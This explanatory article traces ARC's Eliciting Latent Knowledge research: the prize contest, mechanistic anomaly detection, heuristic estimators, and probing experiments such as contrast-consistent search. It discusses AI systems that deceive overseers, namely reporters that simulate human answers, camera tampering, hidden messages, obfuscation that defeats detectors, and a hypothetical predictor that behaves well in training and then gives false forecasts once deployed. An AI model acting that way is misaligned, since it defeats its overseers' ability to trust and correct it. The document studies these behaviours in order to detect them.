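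These methods must define predicting people in a way that separates it from reporting well, since an honest reporter also gives the answers people give in easy cases. The builder could train the detector to predict answers that people are unsure about, which the training data leaves out, or people's estimates of their own uncertainty. One entrant, whose proposal received an honourable mention, described the aim as inducing "mind-blindness". In this proposal, a separate human simulator learns to predict people's answers, a detector tries to predict the simulator's activations from the reporter's, and training rewards the reporter for making the detector fail. The entrant argued that a reporter can easily keep what it knows out of its answers, but would find it harder to simulate a person without leaving a trace in its activations.

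The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s counterexample is a scrambled human simulator. In cryptography, program obfuscation rewrites a program so that its outputs stay the same but its workings are hard to understand. An especially strong form is indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of equal size compute the same function, no feasible computation can tell their scrambled versions apart. ARC noted that experts widely considered this possible, and offered it as an extreme illustration. A scrambled simulator would answer exactly as before, but a detector could learn no more by inspecting it than by asking it questions. ARC thought much simpler scrambling would defeat each of the concrete proposals.

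Two proposals extended the 2021 report's penalty on reporters that work with many different predictors. A bad reporter could avoid that penalty by first testing its predictor, so the proposals also penalized any reporter that a small change, such as deleting the test, would make work with many predictors. The same trick defeats both proposals, because if the reporter's test and simulator are scrambled together, removing the test can be as hard as learning a human simulator from scratch.

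ARC gave these ideas only honourable mentions, so it evidently did not regard scrambling as much of an extra assumption. A commenter on ARC's forum post disagreed, citing the time and program size that obfuscation requires. In 2017, obfuscating a function that checks whether 32 inputs are all on took 23.5 minutes and produced an 11.6-gigabyte program. By another method, obfuscating a circuit that multiplies two-bit numbers would take about 10²⁷ years. The commenter doubted that a scrambled simulator could ever need less computation than a straightforward translator.

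The reply from ARC's side was that such obfuscation, if possible at all, should multiply the original program's computation by a fixed factor that depends only on the level of security. Suppose the simulator takes 200 units of computation and scrambling multiplies this by a million, to 200 million. Training would still favor the scrambled simulator over a translator that takes a billion. *Prizes for ELK proposals* lets the breaker make the gap between simulator and translator as large as it likes, so the breaker can always choose a gap larger than the fixed factor. The factor would matter a great deal if the gap were small.

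The commenter accepted this as a counterexample under ARC's rules but still expected the detectors to win in practice. They argued that training shapes a network's activations so that other parts of the network can use them, and that another network should be able to learn to use them too, even though they look incomprehensible to us. The respondent agreed that gradient descent can probably learn to use whatever it has scrambled. But these proposals work only if unscrambling a human simulator is simpler than turning a direct translator into a human simulator, which nobody had shown.

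## Whom the contest brought into alignment research

ARC was already looking for staff when it published its report in December 2021. *ARC is hiring!* advertised for one or two researchers to join Christiano and Xu in early 2022, and for interns. Applicants needed no research background. ARC mainly wanted people who were excited about proposing the kinds of algorithms and counterexamples in the report, and it counted having ideas about ELK as a good sign "even if they don't work". Candidates had a two-hour remote interview and then a day on site, followed by a longer trial where possible. Researchers would earn $150,000 to $400,000 a year and interns $15,000 a month.

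The contest let people try this kind of work before deciding whether to apply for a job. They could also learn it in public, with ARC's researchers answering questions.

### Beginners' questions

In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC encouraged people to ask about anything they didn't understand, "no matter how 'dumb'", and promised to do its best to answer. The forum copy of the announcement drew more than a hundred comments. One reader asked whether it would be easier to train the AI to look at how the diamond reflects and refracts light. Another said that a discussion group had got stuck on the robber, who seemed to be an outside adversary, when the real worry was an AI that fools people.

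Some participants taught each other. One suggested training the predictor to use only concepts that people share. Another, who admitted to not feeling fully sure of the material, replied that the best predictor might need concepts that people can't understand, so a developer who ruled them out could lose to a competitor who didn't. The second participant was explaining ARC's requirement that an honest system predict about as well as an ordinary one.

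Other questions improved the arguments. One reader noticed that ARC's counterexample to penalizing "downstream" reading seemed to require tampering in the training data, and offered a version that didn't. An early prizewinner, who had been on the forum for about a month, said the award made them want to try harder.

A longer exchange took place after the results came out, when an anonymous entrant argued that ARC had misjudged a proposal. This entrant wanted to reverse the usual reporter by training a generator that goes from a question *Q* and an answer *A* to the predictor's state *z*, with a penalty on its complexity. To answer a question, the system would try each possible answer and choose the one with the largest value of

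P(*A* | *Q*) × P(*z* | *Q*, *A*).

The entrant hoped that the simplest generator would go straight from the word "diamond" to the predictor's representation of a diamond. A generator based on human beliefs would also have to work out which fakes could make a person say "diamond".

ARC's respondent first criticized another of the entrant's submissions by mistake. After noticing the error, they came to see the appeal of the idea and sketched a new counterexample. The generator could assume that nobody has tampered with the camera until it produces evidence of tampering, and then stop trusting the human's answer. The respondent said this was not yet a formal description and promised to think about it more. The entrant had received several rounds of detailed criticism from a working researcher, which is good training, but the exchange also shows how easily ARC could misread one of 197 entries.

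### How much time it took

Holden Karnofsky publicly encouraged people to enter. As a member of ARC's board, he wanted it to hire well, but he argued that people who would never work there should enter too. He compared entering to visiting a charity before deciding whether to recommend it, which may not settle the question but makes the visitor a better judge. People who recruit alignment researchers, for example, would learn what they were recruiting for. Karnofsky also thought that people with plenty of money and talent wanted to reduce the risks of AI, but that uncertainty about how hard alignment would be was holding them back.

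He considered ELK a good place to start because the field was so young that entrants needed to read little earlier work. When he read a draft of the report, he asked why some very basic steps wouldn't solve the problem. The authors had assumed readers would see why, and they changed the text.

Karnofsky and several others described the time they had spent or expected to spend:

| Person | Background | Time | Result |
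| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karnofsky | Almost no formal technical education, but many conversations with Christiano | 20 to 30 hours | Proposals that would have earned $15,000 |
| Ajeya Cotra, co-author of the report | Undergraduate computer science, and a job that mostly involves writing | 20 hours, if she had started from the finished report | An even chance of $5,000, by her estimate |
| A commenter with a long background in alignment | Computer science and machine learning | About 6 hours | A proposal and its counterexample |
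| A machine-learning engineer | About 7 years of experience | 2 hours | Two ideas, not yet submitted |
| A software engineer | About 15 years of experience, almost none in machine learning | 8 hours, with about 12 more planned | Understood much of the report, but had no proposal yet |

Karnofsky was not excited about his proposals as progress on alignment. He had wanted to understand the report well enough to "nitpick it", and thought he had succeeded.

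The machine-learning engineer had held back for fear of wasting ARC's time, the kind of self-doubt ARC worried about. Mark Xu replied that ARC would like to hear the ideas. In the same discussion, he gave a rule of thumb for who suits this research. Someone with a technical background who is new to alignment might be a "pretty good fit" if they can produce a decent proposal after spending about 10 hours each on reading the report, resolving confusions and looking for an idea. Someone who has already thought a lot about alignment might be a good researcher if they can produce one in two to eight hours. Xu expected many existing alignment researchers to need less than an hour.

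Xu added that success within the time suggests a person might be good at the work, but that a good researcher might also fail. This makes the contest more useful for finding candidates than for ruling them out. Xu was giving his own judgment and did not cite any record of how people who passed the test did later. The test favors people who can quickly construct methods and counterexamples on paper, a skill that matters more at ARC than at an organization that mainly runs experiments.

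### Newcomers and people already in the field

Many winners were already familiar with alignment. Victoria Krakovna, Carl Shulman and Beth Barnes already worked in the field, and ARC had thanked Shulman for his comments when it announced the report. Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell had proposed solutions before the contest opened. The contest did not bring such people into alignment research, though the prizes may have persuaded them to spend more time on ELK.

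Jacob Hilton's career comes closest to what the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped for. He won two prizes in the first round, so he had entered by mid-January 2022. He was already working at OpenAI, so the contest did not introduce him to AI research, but he later became ARC's head. If the contest drew him to ARC, it helped the organization a great deal. However, ARC was advertising research jobs at the same time, and someone who could win two prizes so early might well have joined without the contest.

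The same difficulty applies to any winner who later found a job in alignment. ARC gave prizes to people who were good at alignment theory and willing to spend their free time on it, and such people were more likely than most to enter the field anyway.

Another entrant's first-hand account is better evidence of the contest's influence, though the prizes may not have directly affected this person. The entrant had moved to Berkeley shortly before the contest to learn about AI safety, and later reviewed the ELK report. According to the review, ELK was one of the main topics of conversation in Berkeley in January and February 2022. People held weekend retreats about it and discussed their proposals over lunch and dinner. Many junior researchers used it as their first chance to find out whether theoretical work suited them.

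The reviewer invited a friend to Berkeley to work on ELK with them. She came, met people in AI safety and later moved there to develop her technical skills. By the time of the review, she was a research resident at the AI company Anthropic, working on ways to supervise a model through the reasoning it writes out. The reviewer guessed that the invitation had sped up her career considerably, but did not know whether she would have had a similar opportunity without it.

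This account describes how ELK led to her move, which a list of prizes and later jobs cannot show. But it is a single case, told by the person who invited her.

The reviewer guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with ELK, and quite plausibly more than 500. The contest's numbers make the lower figure credible. At the first round's rate of 30 proposals from 25 people, all 197 proposals would have come from about 164 people. For the total to reach 500, about two other people must have worked on the problem for every entrant, which is possible if discussion in Berkeley was as widespread as the reviewer remembers.

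Some of this influence came from the report rather than the contest. ARC published the report before it offered any prizes, and continued to use it to introduce its work long after the contest closed. In 2025, ARC's *Researcher (expression of interest)* still referred to the report to describe ARC's overall agenda to applicants. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) is by a visitor who had stopped following technical safety research closely during a PhD and had known ARC's approach only through ELK.

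### Was it a good use of money and time?

The contest was an expensive way to hire one or two people. Its $274,000 in awards would have paid for 18 months of internships at ARC's rate, or almost two years of a researcher's salary at the bottom of ARC's range. ARC would have needed another way to choose those people, but interviews and trial days cost far less.

The prize money looks better spent if ARC was paying many people to learn. If each proposal took 20 hours, Cotra's estimate for reading the report and working out an idea, the 197 proposals would represent 3,940 hours, or about two years of full-time work by one person, and the awards would come to roughly $70 an hour. At an average of 30 hours, the figure would be about $46. Cotra put her own expected return well above $125 an hour because she might also have won a larger prize, but she had spent about 100 hours helping to write the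 report and had often talked to Christiano. Most entrants had neither advantage, and 141 proposals received no money.

Judging also took time from an organization with only two researchers. If reading, assessing and answering each entry took an hour on average, the entries would have occupied one person for about five weeks. ARC had also offered to comment on rough outlines and answer questions, but warned that it might run out of time if many people took part.

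The earlier AI Alignment Prize had run into this problem. It received 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in successive rounds, and its organizers cited their limited time and the prize's lack of prestige as obstacles. One commenter wrote that, as far as they could see, every winner either worked on alignment full-time or had funding that allowed them to. Another complained that the prize mostly rewarded work people would have done anyway.

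The second complaint applied less to the ELK contest, which set a specific new problem and gave people about six weeks, so few could have submitted work they had already finished. Its $1,000 honourable mentions also resembled the first commenter's suggestion that the earlier prize pay smaller amounts for good attempts that did not win. But entrants still needed 20 or 30 free hours within those six weeks, which students and people with grants could find more easily than someone with a demanding job.

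Later reviewers of the ELK report differed on what this attention had achieved. One ranked the report among the most important forum posts of 2021 for the growth of the AI safety community, partly because it got so many people to think about the same problem at once. The reviewer who had invited a friend to Berkeley also found this valuable, but worried that it had reduced independent thinking. This reviewer had heard people ask whether ELK was the whole of alignment, and whether the reporter would have to be superintelligent. ARC could have prevented some of this confusion by explaining more clearly where ELK fitted into a larger plan. A third reviewer praised the report as a model for drawing people into alignment, but had given up after a few pages because it took so much effort to read.

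The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was pleased that so many people had engaged with ELK. Their proposals converged on ideas ARC already had, which lowers the contest's value as research much more than its value as training. An entrant who independently proposes rewarding answers that help a second AI, and then discovers how hidden messages defeat the idea, has learned something useful to the field. ARC's researchers had to learn the same thing, and already knowing it made them better teachers.

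It is harder to establish whether the training lasted. A fair test would follow everyone who entered and compare them with similar people who considered entering but did not. ARC's list of winners is a poor starting point because it leaves out people who received only honourable mentions and those whose proposals were unsuccessful. The least experienced entrants are probably overrepresented among the people left out, and a first serious attempt at alignment research could have made the most difference to them.

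## From training a reporter to explaining a model: late 2022 and 2023

By November 2022, nine months after the contest closed, ARC had largely stopped looking for a better way to train a reporter. It now wanted to explain why the predictor makes its usual forecasts and to flag any new forecast produced in a different way. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano traces this plan to the 2021 report, where examining the reasons for consistency was ARC's top candidate for a solution. He says ARC shifted its focus almost entirely to that candidate over the following year, and he does not credit the contest with any part in the change.

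ARC's first version of the idea was still a regularizer. It looked for the simplest explanation of the predictor's behavior, which ARC hoped would leave out rare events such as tampering. In its post on finding gliders, ARC judged that this worked better than other ways of regularizing a reporter, but not always, because the simplest explanation might be wrong, just as the reporter a regularizer favors might be dishonest. ARC therefore turned to considering every explanation that covered the ordinary cases well enough, and trusting a new forecast only if all of them covered it too.

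### The normal reason for a forecast

The plan, which ARC calls mechanistic anomaly detection, goes like this in the vault:

1. Collect cases in which the diamond appears to stay on its pedestal and really does.
2. Find an explanation, *π*, of why the predictor so often forecasts a diamond on camera in these cases.
3. When the predictor forecasts a diamond in a new case, check whether *π* accounts for that forecast.
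4. If it does not, treat the forecast as possible tampering.

The forecasts in the first step share a pattern that needs explaining: millions of pixels form a picture of a diamond, several cameras show it consistently from different angles, and it looks like the same diamond from one minute to the next. ARC wants an explanation that starts from the predictor's weights and the kind of inputs it receives, and shows how the computation produces this pattern. Explaining the pattern only by the predictor's training on real footage doesn't help to tell one forecast from another.

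Suppose the predictor simulates physics. The explanation for the diamond appearing on camera might be that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms, and that the arrangement survives small disturbances. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the forecast footage is the same, but the atoms have changed, so the old explanation no longer accounts for it. The footage stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and built something that reflects light in the same way. Even an atom-for-atom copy would set off the alarm, because the arrangement did not survive by resisting small disturbances. Christiano thinks we could plausibly define an action as not stealing the diamond if it leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason.

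This method does not require anyone to find "diamond" among the predictor's concepts. The explanation can be enormous, and its terms can be activations that mean nothing to a person, as long as a computer can check whether it covers a new case. In a reply on the Alignment Research Center's forum post, Christiano told a reader that researchers could follow such an explanation if they wanted to but did not have to. The method also does not push training toward a human simulator, because it does not reward agreement with people. People only have to choose the ordinary cases well, but the method gives them an alarm rather than a reporter that can answer their questions.

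Christiano thought the same alarm might catch a model that behaves well in training and turns on its developers later. He imagined a video predictor that secretly wants paperclips. During training it forecasts accurately to survive, so its forecasts depend on its beliefs about the world. Once deployed, it gives false forecasts to help a robot rebellion, so they depend on its strategy instead. If the alarm detects the difference, developers can shut the model down and retrain it on the case that triggered the alarm. This may not be enough if even a brief shutdown would be a catastrophe.

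### Explaining a glider

The Alignment Research Center illustrates the plan with an example from the Game of Life. Two sensors, A and B, lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each fires when its cell is alive, which happens on 0.1% of time steps. If the sensors fired independently, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but scientists watching them see this on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. The scientists suspect that something travels from A to B and call it a glider, though they don't know what it is made of.

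They train a model to generate realistic sensor readings. Internally, the model fills a large grid at random with 10% of the cells alive, runs the rules, and reads off the two cells. An explanation that treats every cell as independent predicts no link between the sensors. A better explanation adds that the five cells of a glider have about a 0.004% chance per cell of appearing, that a glider will probably meet nothing on its way, and that one crossing A reaches B 100 steps later. This raises the predicted rate from 0.0001% to about 0.004%, which is still less than half the observed rate, but the explanation now includes the main cause.

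To check a new case, the method tests whether those five cells appeared on the diagonal and their path stayed clear. If two separate gliders happened to hit the sensors 100 steps apart, the test fails, and the method reports an anomaly.

Real behavior will have several causes, some of which the owner doesn't want. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the link between the sensors, and a pattern called an acorn, which grows outward and can hit both, accounts for the remaining 0.01%. Nobody has labelled these causes. If cause *k* has probability *pₖ*, ARC calls a set of causes *S* plausibly good when

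Σ *pₖ* over *S* ≥ (1 − *ε*) × Σ *pₖ* over all causes,

where *ε* is a small number chosen to be larger than the share of bad causes in the training cases. The method raises an alarm if any plausibly good set fails to account for the new case. With *ε* at 0.1%, a set without acorns still explains 99.99% of the link, so acorns always set off the alarm. A set without gliders explains only 0.01%, so it does not qualify, and gliders pass.

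This also gives false alarms. If a billion harmless causes are equally common and *ε* is one in a billion, each of them can be left out, so each looks suspicious. ARC considers such errors manageable, because the owner can choose a smaller *ε* or have the AI propose plans that succeed for the usual mix of reasons.

A worse failure occurs if someone can split an explanation by irrelevant details. Suppose cell 33,004 is alive in the new case, along with enough other details to make the combination rare in training. One part of the explanation could cover gliders that appear with this combination, and another part all other gliders. Dropping the first part would hardly affect the training cases but would leave the new case unexplained. Because every new case has some rare combination of details, every new case would be an anomaly. ARC hoped to prevent this by starting from one explanation that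 leaves out such details and allowing only genuine parts of it, which requires a precise definition of a part.

### Good plans with unusual causes

Christiano's method would flag a clever new defence against thieves just as it would flag a hacked camera. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the training cases, the normal reason it stayed safe is that nobody tried, so stopping a thief in a new way would count as an anomaly. Yet an owner would want a powerful AI partly because it can think of such defences. One commenter on the forum copy of Christiano's post, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), objected that the typical important case involves wanting to do things for unusual reasons. Christiano had conceded in the post that his method might "work too well".

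He replies that an AI limited to familiar mechanisms could still do things no human could, and that an alarm is enough to catch a model that turns on its developers, though neither point helps the vault's owner much. His main hope is a second sensor. If the diamond sits on a pressure plate, the camera and the plate ordinarily agree because both depend on the diamond being there. ARC would consider only explanations that cover this agreement in the training cases and each sensor's reading, taken separately, in the new case. It would then check whether every such explanation must also cover the agreement in the new case.

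If the vault stops a thief with a new defence, an explanation of the camera's picture and the weight reading also covers why they match. Any explanation of the picture has to include the new defence keeping the diamond safe, and it already contains the link from a safe diamond to both readings. If a thief fakes both readings, an explanation can cover the false picture and the false weight separately without covering why they match, so only the thief sets off the alarm. Christiano thought this plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) mostly put it aside until it had a definition of explanation to test it with. ARC said that without something like it, an anomaly detector could be useful but would not solve ELK.

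It is also unclear what should count as a different reason. ARC considers an AI that has to put a real strawberry on a plate. A strawberry that a robot picks in a field should pass, at least with the help of the second-sensor idea, while a laboratory fake or an exact atomic copy should fail. Christiano first thought that rejecting the atomic copy was a fault in the method, then decided it was right, because an AI told to move him across a room should not kill him and put a perfect copy on the other side. But a strawberry grown from a synthesized strawberry genome would also fail, and many people would call that a strawberry. The result depends on how much of an object's history counts as part of the normal reason.

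### The presumption of independence

All of this relies on a notion of explanation that ARC did not have. A proof that a network's weights produce a lasting diamond would be enough, but nobody expects to find one for a complex model. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) looked for a weaker kind of explanation in the way mathematicians guess at answers they cannot prove. When ARC released the paper, it called the problem "currently central to our approach" to ELK.

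The presumption of independence is the rule of treating two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think they are connected. Under this rule, the best guess for the average of *XY* is the average of *X* times the average of *Y*. For example, nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2), but the rule makes it easy to estimate how common they are.

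The density of primes near *N* is roughly 1/ln *N*, so about one number in 13.8 near one million is prime. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true for about (1/13.8)² ≈ 0.0052 of numbers. But they are related, because whether a small prime divides *x* affects whether it divides *x* + 2. If *x* is odd, so is *x* + 2, so both are odd with probability 1/2 rather than 1/4, which doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 lowers it. If the two numbers were independent, 3 would divide neither with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. But 3 never divides both *x* and *x* + 2, and it divides one of them two times out of three, so it divides neither with probability 1/3. This multiplies the estimate by 3/4. For any prime *p* above 2, the factor is *p*(*p* − 2)/(*p* − 1)².

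| Shared divisibility taken into account | Factor | Estimated share of numbers that start a twin prime pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 0.0052 |
| By 2 | 2 | 0.0105 |
| By 3 as well | 3/4 | 0.0079 |
| By 5 as well | 15/16 | 0.0074 |
| By 7 as well | 35/36 | 0.0072 |
| By every prime | 1.32 in total | 0.0069 |

We should therefore expect about 69 twin prime pairs, rather than 52, among 10,000 consecutive numbers near one million. The paper reports that the corrected formula seems to agree with experiment.

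A new argument can also overturn an estimate. The same reasoning gives 0.0052 for pairs of primes that differ by 1, but that estimate doesn't account for the fact that one of the two numbers is always even. Fermat's last theorem is a subtler case. Treating powers as randomly scattered numbers suggests that *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³ almost certainly has a solution in positive whole numbers. But further analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one, and there are no small ones, so the estimated probability falls from 1 to 0. The probabilities in these arguments account only for chance, not for the possibility that somebody has overlooked something.

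### What a heuristic estimator would do

The paper proposes to turn this kind of reasoning into a program called a heuristic estimator. The program takes a formal expression for a quantity *X* and a set of arguments *π*₁, …, *πₙ*, and returns a single number, *Ẽ*(*X*, *π*₁, …, *πₙ*), as its best estimate of *X*. If *X* is 1 when a statement is true and 0 when it is false, the number is the statement's probability. For twin primes, one argument might account for the effect of divisibility by 2, and another for the effect of divisibility by 3.

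A program that checks proofs takes a statement and one attempted proof, and outputs "true", "false" or "don't know". It outputs "don't know" until it is given a proof, and its answer is then final. A heuristic estimator gives a number even with no arguments, and a later argument can always change that number. It needs the whole set of arguments because they may push the estimate in different directions.

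Christiano and colleagues want an estimator to have six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates add up: *Ẽ*(*aX* + *bY*) = *aẼ*(*X*) + *bẼ*(*Y*), given the same arguments.
- For a proof that *X* is at least 0, there is a matching argument that keeps the estimate at or above 0, whatever other arguments come with it.
- An irrelevant argument changes nothing.
- Repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing.
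- If no argument gives a reason to connect *X* and *Y*, then *Ẽ*(*XY*) = *Ẽ*(*X*) × *Ẽ*(*Y*).

They can state the fourth and the last only informally, because neither "irrelevant" nor "a reason to connect" has a definition yet. They deliberately do not require every argument to improve the estimate. In the table above, the correction for 2 moves the estimate from 0.0052 to 0.0105, further from 0.0069. Someone who picks arguments to mislead an estimator will usually succeed.

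They knew of no estimator with all six properties. One crude candidate uses only proofs of upper and lower limits on *X* and returns the midpoint. Suppose *A* and *B* are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them. The midpoint estimate for *AB* is 1/2, although a sensible guess would be 1/4. It is also 1/2 for *A*(1 − *B*), (1 − *A*)*B* and (1 − *A*)(1 − *B*). The four estimates add up to 2, even though the products themselves always add up to 1.

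Another candidate follows a computation step by step and treats the inputs to every step as unrelated. For one small logic circuit in the paper, it estimates a 47% chance that the output is 1. The true figure is 25%, and the estimate is off because two of the gates share an input. The method also estimates the average of *z*² as 0 when *z* averages 0, because it treats the two factors in *z* × *z* as unrelated.

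Tracking how pairs of quantities vary together fixes the error with *z*². Extending this to groups of three or more gives a method that the paper calls cumulant propagation, after the statistics that measure these joint variations. Tracking every group in a large network takes too much computation, so the arguments are used to select the groups that matter, but this can produce impossible estimates. Suppose *A*, *B* and *C* are three copies of one quantity with average 0 and variance 1, and an argument includes the fact that *A* varies with *B* and with *C* but omits that *B* varies with *C*. The estimate for the average of (*B* + *C* − *A*)² is then 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 − 2 = −1, while the true value is 1. A square cannot have a negative average, so an estimator that gives this result does not respect even a trivial proof.

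Running the computation on random inputs and averaging the results would avoid such absurdities, and it is often more reliable than any heuristic argument. Although this technically counts as a heuristic estimator, Christiano and colleagues reject it because it shows only that an output is common, not why. It would give the same average for a program too scrambled to understand. They want an estimator that works forward from the program's structure, as a proof does, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. The explanation matters for ELK because a genuine diamond and a hacked camera give the same output. In a later paper, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, the Alignment Research Center continued the search for a formal definition.

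### Do explanations exist, and could anyone find them?

A definition of an explanation is useful only if there are reasons that someone can state for what large networks do. The paper's evidence that explanations exist comes from mathematics. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Mathematicians found a heuristic argument for this, apparently many decades later. Christiano and colleagues believe that most well-studied patterns of this kind now have an explanation. They also sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and thought they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures, though they warn against taking the figure too seriously.

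This is decent evidence about numbers, but much weaker evidence about a network with billions of weights that gradient descent has adjusted to fit human text or video. Such a network might produce a behavior through a vast number of small effects, and an explanation that listed them all would be little better than running the network on every input. The paper counts exhaustive checking as a valid explanation but a bad one, because every step seems to work out by coincidence, so the whole proof is as surprising as the thing it explains. The paper suggests log *Ẽ*(*φ*, *π*) − |*π*| as a rough measure of an explanation's quality, where *φ* is the behavior and |*π*| is the length of the explanation.

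In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says its plan is most likely to fail at finding explanations, and that it has no simple argument for why finding them should be possible. Its best hope is that finding an explanation takes no more work than finding the model did. If GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, uses "happy" and "smile" together, 175 billion parameters may be enough to explain why. Training could then improve the model and its explanation at the same time.

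The Game of Life is a counterexample to the simple version of this hope. Its rules fit in about 200 bits, but some regularity in it might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC answers that a pattern can cause a noticeable regularity in a random grid only if it appears there fairly often, so a search that takes no more computation than running the grid should find it. ARC had found no clear counterexample to this more careful version, but had no strong argument for it either.

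A sceptic could object that ARC was only moving the whole difficulty of alignment into the task of finding an explanation. ARC replies that people usually find alignment hard because they can't even define what they want. A formal definition of explanation would at least give them a precise search problem, and it would give researchers who study the inside of networks a clear target. Those researchers usually want explanations a person can understand, and ARC expects explanations to be easier to find without that requirement.

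### Reasons that nobody can tell apart

An explanation of the ordinary cases helps only if a computer can feasibly check whether it covers a new case. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano doubts that such a check is always possible. His hardest example is the Fermat test for prime numbers.

One can test whether a number *n* is prime by picking a random number *a* below it and checking whether *aⁿ* leaves a remainder of *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes for every *a*, but so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because its prime factors are all different and because subtracting 1 from each gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. A prime passes for a simpler reason, because its only prime factor is itself.

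Suppose someone sees random numbers pass the test and takes "*n* is prime" as the normal reason. If they then search for a number that passes and has a property rare among primes, they may find a Carmichael number instead of a prime. In the same way, a search for plans that keep a diamond on camera could find one that works by tampering. If no feasible computation could distinguish the normal reason from tampering, then in a sense the predictor itself would not know about the tampering.

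Better tests can tell primes from Carmichael numbers, so this is not a real counterexample. Christiano had no example of two clearly different mechanisms that no known method could tell apart efficiently. But mathematicians had the Fermat test long before the better ones, and he saw no obvious way for a computer to get from the Fermat test to a better one automatically. He gave maybe a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

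That is a low figure for what ARC called its "plan A". Christiano replies that if no efficient procedure can recognise tampering, the alternatives would fail too. Gradient descent could not learn an honest reporter even from perfect labels, and understanding the network's internals would not help either. His argument explains why ARC did not go back to designing reporter objectives, but it does not make the new plan more likely to succeed.

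ARC also had fallback options. One was to make the sensors so hard to fool that guarding the diamond would be easier than tampering. Christiano found relying on this frightening, because the most capable AI systems would in effect have an incentive to tamper, and only the balance of physical power would stop them. Another option was to define "knowing" precisely enough to check that an AI understands when it is tampering.

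In late 2022, ARC was devoting about a third of its research to defining explanations and another third to using them to detect anomalies, and it planned to devote roughly 30% to finding explanations. Xu discussed the plan's progress and next steps on the podcast AXRP in July 2023. Other researchers later tested anomaly detectors on real networks, as in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a staff member's personal account, by 2026 nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and it was mostly on hold while ARC worked on explaining why models perform well in the first place.

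## Experiments by other groups on ARC's problem, 2022 to 2026

While ARC worked on ELK theoretically, other groups tested related ideas on language models. They first had to restate the problem in a form that experiments could test. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim as finding patterns in a network's activations that robustly track the truth, even when the network's output is not trusted. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations and scores whether a statement is true. A probe has the same role as ARC's reporter, but researchers normally fit it after the model has been trained and keep it very simple.

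### Truth as consistency

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, took up ELK as a project, and its project page describes the work as building on contrast-consistent search (CCS). Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced this method, which fits a probe without any labels and so cannot learn the labellers' mistakes. It works as follows:

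1. Write out a yes/no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Record the model's activations for each version.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the word.
4. Fit a probe that gives the two versions probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true, and minimize the average of [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

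The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Always outputting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25 per question, while outputting 0.9 and 0.1 gives a loss of 0.01.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of the datasets. On the other five, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. They also began prompts with wrongly answered questions to induce wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues took this as a first sign that a model's knowledge can be identified separately from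 its answers.

The CCS loss has no term for truth. A probe can have a loss of exactly zero by tracking any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. It gives 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. A probe that reports what a confident person believes also has zero loss, because someone who believes a statement also rejects its negation. ARC had already argued in its 2021 report that consistency alone cannot separate a direct translator from a human simulator. Which feature CCS finds depends on which stands out most in the activations.

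The loss also does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", and Burns and colleagues reported the better of the two accuracies. According to Mallen and colleagues, Fabien Roger found that this choice alone was enough for some probes with random weights to score well. They also cite a May 2023 post in which Scott Emmons argued that the paired statements drive the method's performance. Another 2023 post, *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, reports the effect described in its title, but Burns and colleagues had balanced their labels. A further critique, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, followed in December 2023.

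### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI wanted models that would give wrong answers on cue while still having the right ones. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it names Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he agrees that 203 + 114 = 417 and rejects 317.

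The main test trains a probe on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and then applies it to the hardest quarter with Bob. This copies the position of ARC's vault owner, who can label only easy cases and needs answers in hard ones where the output is false. The score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing. Mallen and colleagues convert it into the share of a gap that the probe recovers:

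share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

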